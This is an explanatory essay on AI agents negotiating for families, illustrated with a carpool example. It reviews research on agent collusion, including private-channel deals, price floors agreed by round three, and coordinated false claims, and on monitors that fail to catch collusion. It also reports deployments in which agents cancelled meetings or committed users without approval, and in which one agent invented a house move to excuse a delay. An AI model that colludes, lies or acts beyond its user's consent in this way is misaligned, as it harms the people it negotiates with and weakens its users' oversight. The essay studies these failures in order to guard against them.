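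Ames cares most about the start and Brandt about the end, so Brandt's agent names 1:00 as its start and Ames's agent names 5:00 as its end. Each family gives up an hour on the part it cares less about, and Costa is now two hours from its preferred time at both ends. In November, Yu (2026) proved in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* that almost every rule for choosing an interval has this weakness. Among rules that use only people's favourite intervals, the exceptions either fix one end in advance or respond to just one person. For an odd number of people, the median is the only rule that is strategy-proof, treats everyone alike and never picks an interval that everyone would agree to change. The families therefore can't protect themselves from vote trading by switching to a better rule of this kind.

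### Nineteen models and a private channel

Economic theory identifies when collusion would benefit the colluders, but not whether language models would attempt it. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion in teams of agents with a common goal. The teams divided up software tickets, moved patients and supplies through hospitals, or scheduled meetings to maximize attendance. The agents talked first, and then each made its own choices.

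Each task has an explicit score, so the researchers can calculate *regret*, which is how far a result falls short of the best one. They also calculate how much more each agent could have scored by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the average shortfall of the agents outside the coalition minus the average shortfall of those inside it. If the colluders fall 1 point short on average and the others 5, the advantage is 4. Separately, GPT-5.4 read the conversations and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

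In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents got a private channel but no hint that they should collude. In another version, the researchers told the pair to maximise their combined score. The table compares both with runs that had only a public channel. The 19 models included GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | Private channel only | Private channel, told to favour the pair |
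|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first column are weak evidence, because about half the models would be above zero by chance even if the channel had no effect. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so there may have been no real gain.

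The average collusion rating of the agents' conversations did rise, by 0.51, but some of the change was probably harmless. In one private message that the paper gives as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits it, suggests its partner take another, and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. According to the abstract, most models showed a propensity to collude, but the paper's statistical tests support this only for how the agents talked.

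Individual models may still differ. Nakamura and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini 50 times and found that the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because it already showed a large effect, and they treat the result as exploratory. Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones.

### Plots that came to nothing

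Agents told to collude often made a plan in conversation and then chose something else, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In one test, two of six agents running on Kimi K2 were told to collude. They got little benefit even when they could choose first, because they passed up better options that were still open. Across the 19 models, the collusion rating and the coalition advantage were not significantly related. How suspicious a conversation looks is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone was harmed.

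The colluders' position mattered more. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little. The nearest equivalent among the families is the initiator's agent in IMAP, whose sum the others can't check.

In the meeting task, several GPT-4.1 mini agents spread the same false claim, for example that one participant was away all week. The more agents repeated it, the more the others believed it, although the group's overall score was affected less. An agent can catch a single liar by comparing reports, but this doesn't work when two agents tell the same lie.

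### Price floors by round three

Agents colluded much more readily in a pricing game that Anthropic described in August 2026. Three to eight agents each bought goods at the same wholesale price of 10 and resold them, trying to maximise their own profit. In standard theory, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to 10. When the agents had a private channel, one argued in the first round that a price war would only cut everyone's profit margin. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

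Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone doesn't prove it, because sellers with identical costs would also end up at the same price if they competed fully. The crucial fact is how far the price stayed above 10, which Anthropic doesn't give. If it stayed high, these agents colluded without talking, which the people in Feri and colleagues' experiment rarely did.

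The carpool differs from this game, where all the sellers gain from a high price and the buyers have no say. Brandt and Costa agree only in part, since Brandt would still rather leave at 5:00, and the family that loses, Ames, belongs to the group. A 5:30 carpool is worth nothing to Ames, so Ames could quit, and the others would lose the family that can drive most cheaply. A closer family equivalent is several parents' agents trying to hire the same babysitter. If the agents privately agree on a maximum hourly rate, every family gains and the babysitter earns less.

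Meeting every week makes a secret deal easier to keep, because Brandt's agent can stop cooperating after one betrayal, and Costa's can return a favour next week instead of paying for it. But it also makes the deal riskier, because neighbours who discover they have been cheated may end a friendship as well as a carpool. The sellers in Anthropic's game didn't face that risk, and an agent would consider it only if its instructions or training gave it a reason to. Nobody seems to have tested collusion between agents whose users know one another.

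### Open channels, records and audits

The simplest precaution is to let agents discuss the joint plan only where every family's agent can read the messages, but this would also stop Ames's agent from telling Brandt's in confidence about a hospital appointment. A looser rule would allow private messages about reasons but require agents to disclose any deal about votes, reports or payments. Ames's agent could then make its counter-offer. A dishonest agent could ignore the rule, but an honest one would at least know which deals its family hasn't authorised.

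Nakamura and colleagues tested a stronger version with GPT-5.4 mini agents instructed to collude. A monitor running on the same model read the private channel and posted any coalition plans on the public board. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs. But someone would have to run the monitor and let it read every private message, and agents could move to a channel it doesn't cover.

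A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it examines. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *ORBIT* that checking agents' actions one at a time greatly reduced attacks by a single compromised agent in a coding task but gave no measurable protection against collusion. The VCG example suggests why, since reports of $13 and $14 for 5:30 each look ordinary on their own.

Shared records work well for facts that someone can check, but no such record exists for how much a family values 5:30. In the meeting task, Nakamura and colleagues gave every agent a tamper-proof record of the targeted participant's availability. Belief in the false claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none, although the liars kept repeating it.

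Families can also audit outcomes, for example by checking once a term which families got their preferred times and which had to give way. This shows patterns that aren't visible in any single message, but it can't prove collusion. If Ames gets its worst time every week, Brandt and Costa may be colluding, or they may both need a later pick-up. The researchers could calculate coalition advantage because they had the true scores and the names of the suspected colluders. Secure computation would hide even more of the evidence, unless the families agree in advance on when to open the reports.

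Using different models might make silent collusion harder, because agents that share a model probably find it easier to arrive at the same price without talking. But sharing a model doesn't always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and cheated at the same moment. Using different models would help less against agents that can message each other, and the evidence is limited because most teams in *COLOSSEUM* ran on a single model.

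## What happens when real people hand the negotiating to agents?

Most of the experiments so far used simulated users, who don't get annoyed, miss messages or have to deal with their neighbours afterwards. A few projects have given agents to real people, starting with one in a California office around 2000.

### The meeting that moved almost 50 times

In the Electric Elves project, almost a dozen agents worked continuously for seven months at a research institute of the University of Southern California. Each agent represented one person and could, for example, postpone a meeting and tell the other attendees if its user was running late. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) drew lessons from the project about privacy, office social norms and *adjustable autonomy*, which means varying how much an agent decides for itself.

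The first version learned from its user's past decisions when to act alone. Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe described four of its mistakes in 2002:

- One agent cancelled its user's meeting with the division director.
- Another got no reply from its user in time and cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting.
- A third volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, also after a question went unanswered.
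- A fourth postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

The fourth agent applied its learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else. In the second and third cases the agent did ask, so requiring agents to ask first would not have been enough. They also needed a safe way to handle getting no reply.

The researchers rebuilt the agents to plan a sequence of steps. An agent could ask its user, wait, and postpone the meeting once for more time before deciding. It weighed the harm of a wrong decision against the harm of keeping people waiting.

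### PTIME left the choice to the organiser

The research institute SRI International built PTIME, a calendar agent, for CALO, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. CALO also led to Siri, which Apple bought in 2010, according to Yorke-Smith's talk *Evaluating User-Adaptive Systems* (2012).

*Conflict Negotiation Among Personal Calendar Agents* (Berry, Albright and colleagues, 2006) describes how the calendar agent PTIME handled typed requests such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim". The agent queried the other people's agents to estimate how much rescheduling each option would cause, then showed its user several possible schedules. Once the user had picked one, the agent invited the others and gave a reason for the request. They could resolve any clashes through their own agents or decline.

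Three years later, *Mixed-Initiative Negotiation* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2009) argued that such an agent must keep the trust of both its owner and the people it negotiates with. But the project produced little evidence about whether PTIME did. The researchers mostly measured how well it learned in a controlled test environment. *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) reported that the team had paid too little attention to whether people found the system useful and easy to use.

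### Adviser, coach or delegate

A more recent experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), did measure what people gained. In it, 243 people bargained online in 81 groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one at random to make the trade. A game lasted nine turns.

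Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help, in random order. All three kinds ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore the help on any turn. Players received $10 plus a bonus that depended on their trading and averaged $4.50.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Suggests a move that the player can change | Comments on a move the player has drafted | Makes the move, with no veto |
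| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Offers made with its help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in the group's gain, in points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |

The other 21% of players wanted no AI. The last row compares these groups with 72 groups that played without AI in an earlier study and achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain. Only the delegate made a noticeable difference, and that result is uncertain. If the delegate had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for testing three kinds of help. Differences between the players in the two studies could also explain part of the gap.

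Many players valued control for its own sake. One who preferred the adviser liked having "full control", and one who rejected all three wrote, "I don't trust AI bots". By design, the instructions didn't mention that the model bargained better than people usually do, so players had little reason to hand over a turn.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter". People tend to propose small, even swaps, while the model proposed larger ones. Players with the adviser changed 29% of its suggested offers, making them smaller more often than larger. Players with the coach revised only 31% of their offers after hearing its comments, and kept 96% of their initial decisions to accept or decline.

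The figures for completed trades fit this explanation only in part. The table shows the average joint gain per trade.

| Who proposed the trade | Adviser games | Coach games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player with AI help | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| A player alone | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

AI-assisted trades were nearly as good in adviser games as in delegate games, though they should have been much worse if filtering were the main cause. Most of the difference between the games came from trades that people proposed on their own, which were better when a delegate was available.

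Perhaps the other players learned from the delegate's bolder offers what a good trade looked like. Players who never used the delegate for an offer gained 21.6% more than the average player without AI, and slightly more than the players who used it, but this result isn't statistically significant. Players in adviser games saw about as many good AI-assisted trades, yet those who never used the adviser gained nothing extra. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn that strong bargainers may have chosen to make their own offers in the delegate games. The experiment gives some reason to hope that one family's agent can help families without one, but it doesn't establish this.

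Time pressure may also have favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took about ten seconds to answer, which left less time to consider advice. A family choosing a pick-up time can take much longer to decide.

### Happy to let it draft, reluctant to let it send

People who organise events for others set similar limits on what they hand to an agent. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built to schedule guest speakers by email. It tracks who has replied, proposes the next step and shows which of the user's written rules it is following. When a request falls outside the rules, it stops and asks the user. In one example, a speaker wants to appear by video, the organiser types "Zoom is allowed", and the answer becomes a new rule.

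Ten people from a university tried it on two consecutive days with simulated speakers. They rated their comfort out of 7 before the first session and after each session.

| Task for the agent | Before | After two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | about 5.7 | about 6.8 |
| Draft and send it without approval | about 3 | about 4.3 |

Practice made people more comfortable with both, but they remained wary of letting the agent send emails. Their comfort with letting it email to ask for clarification hardly changed. To write such an email, the agent must notice what is unclear and judge how to ask about it, which a fixed rule can't easily cover. Participants relied on the agent more because it flagged unusual cases. In a separate test of 100 messages, it correctly judged whether a message needed the user's attention 93% of the time.

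Two doctoral students then used the system to invite 27 speakers to three real events between August 2025 and February 2026. They approved every action themselves, and both found the system helpful. Each spent at least two hours rehearsing with simulated speakers before using it with real ones, and one said the rehearsal "cannot be skipped". Few families would rehearse that long for a single carpool, although any rules they wrote could carry over to later plans.

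### 186 deals that nobody approved

Project Deal, by contrast, let agents make deals without checking with their users. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each and $100 to spend, then let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should behave. After that, nobody could step in. Anthropic had promised the employees that they could carry out the trades their agents arranged.

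The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. They rated the deals close to the midpoint of a scale from unfair to one side to unfair to the other. In a survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service. The employees were volunteers and work for the company that makes the model, so other people may be less keen.

The marketplace ran three more times, without real exchanges, to compare Claude Opus 4.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38, but people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent got a good deal.

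A quick check with the user could have prevented two of the odder results. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, invented a house move and a new chair to explain its slow reply. The outing still went ahead. Anthropic doesn't recommend deploying agents this way outside an experiment.

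### Netflix codes and surprises

Users of Instinct, the consumer assistant whose agents can contact one another, began posting about it in September 2026. Hylak reproduces two of their posts. One user, whose post had more than a million views, had their agent ask their sister's agent for her Netflix code and joked that they would "never have to talk to my family again". Another told her agent to contact her boyfriend's agent to plan a surprise, then posted what his agent had texted him.

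These are anecdotes from people who found the results funny, so they don't show how often such contacts go well. But the surprise raises a real difficulty, because the boyfriend's agent works for him and would normally tell him what other people ask about him. To help, it would have to keep a secret from its own user on the assumption that he would probably want it to. Hylak gives surprise parties as an example of the unwritten social rules that agents will have to learn.

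Instinct has also begun giving agents their own email addresses, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти переходять у месенджери та беруть на себе повсякденні завдання* (2026). A separate address could help recipients tell whether a person or an agent wrote the message.

### What an agent should bring back to its family

None of these projects tested where an agent should draw the line, so any rule is an inference from what went wrong. One reasonable starting point is to ask the parents when

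chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of interrupting them.

Suppose Ames's agent is 90% sure that 5:00 suits the family this week, and interrupting a parent to check costs about $1 in time and irritation. If the parents can undo a wrong answer the next morning for $2, the expected loss is 20 cents, so the agent should go ahead. If a wrong answer would waste $300 on nonrefundable lodging, the expected loss is $30, so the agent should ask.

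This calculation fails if the agent is wrong about how sure it is. The agent that cancelled the director's meeting had generalised too far from a few examples, so it would probably have reported high confidence. Some decisions should therefore go back to the family however confident the agent is:

- cancelling a plan that other people depend on
- promising a parent's time, such as an extra turn at driving
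- paying money that the family can't get back
- giving someone a password or a private reason

The agent should also count the harm a mistake would do to other families. If Ames's agent wrongly cancels, it wastes the Brandts' and Costas' evening too, and an agent that counts only its own user's loss will ask too rarely.

But Hylak predicts that people who face endless permission requests will turn them all off. As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues suggest a *veto window*, in which the agent announces its next action and goes ahead unless the user objects in time. The researchers caution that the benefit shrinks if users feel they must check everything.

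A veto window is more complicated when three families share a plan. If each family's agent waits an hour before passing the plan on, the carpool takes three hours to settle, and a veto in the last hour means starting over. Sending the plan to all the parents at once, with the same deadline, would be faster. The families also need to agree on how to treat a parent's silence. It could count as approval for a pick-up time within limits the parents have already set, but the Electric Elves mistakes suggest that it should count as a no for anything on the list above.

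### Who has promised what

In Project Deal, the agents closed deals without their users' approval. In PTIME, the people invited could decline after the agents had arranged everything. Folk's Crew feature requires each person to approve what their own agent does for someone else. The three systems differ on when a deal becomes final, and trouble is likely when two families make different assumptions about this. If Costa's agent treats 5:00 as settled and moves the piano lesson, but the Ames parents still expect to approve the time, Costa may give up the lesson slot for nothing.

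Anthropic slightly overstates the gap when it says that legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf don't exist yet. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. But the act wasn't written for agents that improvise, and it doesn't settle who should pay when one goes beyond its instructions. Zhu and colleagues point out that blame could fall on the user, the model or its developers.

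Neighbours will rarely go to court over a carpool, so a shared understanding matters more to them than the law. Agents could mark each message as a question, a provisional offer or a final yes, and state when each provisional offer expires. It also seems fair that a family whose agent mistakenly gave a final yes should compensate the others for what they lost by relying on it. Otherwise, that family would get the benefit of a fast agent while its neighbours bore the risk.

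The need for approval can also become a bargaining tactic. Ames's agent could agree to 5:00, wait for Brandt and Costa to rearrange their day, and then report that the parents insist on 4:30. Human negotiators have long used an absent boss the same way. Ames has less to gain from this tactic if the parents can only accept or reject the plan, and a rejection leads to a fallback that all three families chose beforehand.

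### How a blunt agent affects a friendship

Some Project Deal participants worried about their reputation. One told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another wanted it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but mostly because they started with higher asking prices. Hard bargaining between people who know each other may therefore risk goodwill for little or no financial gain. This is an inference, because the survey covered satisfaction and fairness but didn't track friendships.

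Zhu and colleagues suggest that small, even swaps, which may look inefficient in a chip game, show trustworthiness and an intention to return favours in ordinary life. Their players were strangers who met once, so the experiment couldn't measure the value of such gestures. The software also hid who was using AI. Players might have been warier of the delegate's offers if they had known an AI made them, and in ordinary life a neighbour who found out later might feel deceived.

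Persistent agents could do more damage than rude ones. Asking a sister for her password used to involve a slightly awkward phone call, which limited how often people asked. Awkwardness doesn't deter an agent, so it can ask every week or reopen the pick-up time whenever a slightly better option appears. Each request still tries someone else's patience, as in the office where one agent kept moving the same meeting. A limit on how often an agent may reopen a settled plan would help, and the other families' agents could enforce it by ignoring further requests.

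People should probably write some messages themselves. One of the two event organisers in Long and colleagues' study wanted speakers to "feel they are special" and used the agent's drafts only as a starting point. If Ames has to drop out of the carpool on the morning of Brandt's hospital visit, an agent can find a replacement driver, but the apology should come from a parent.
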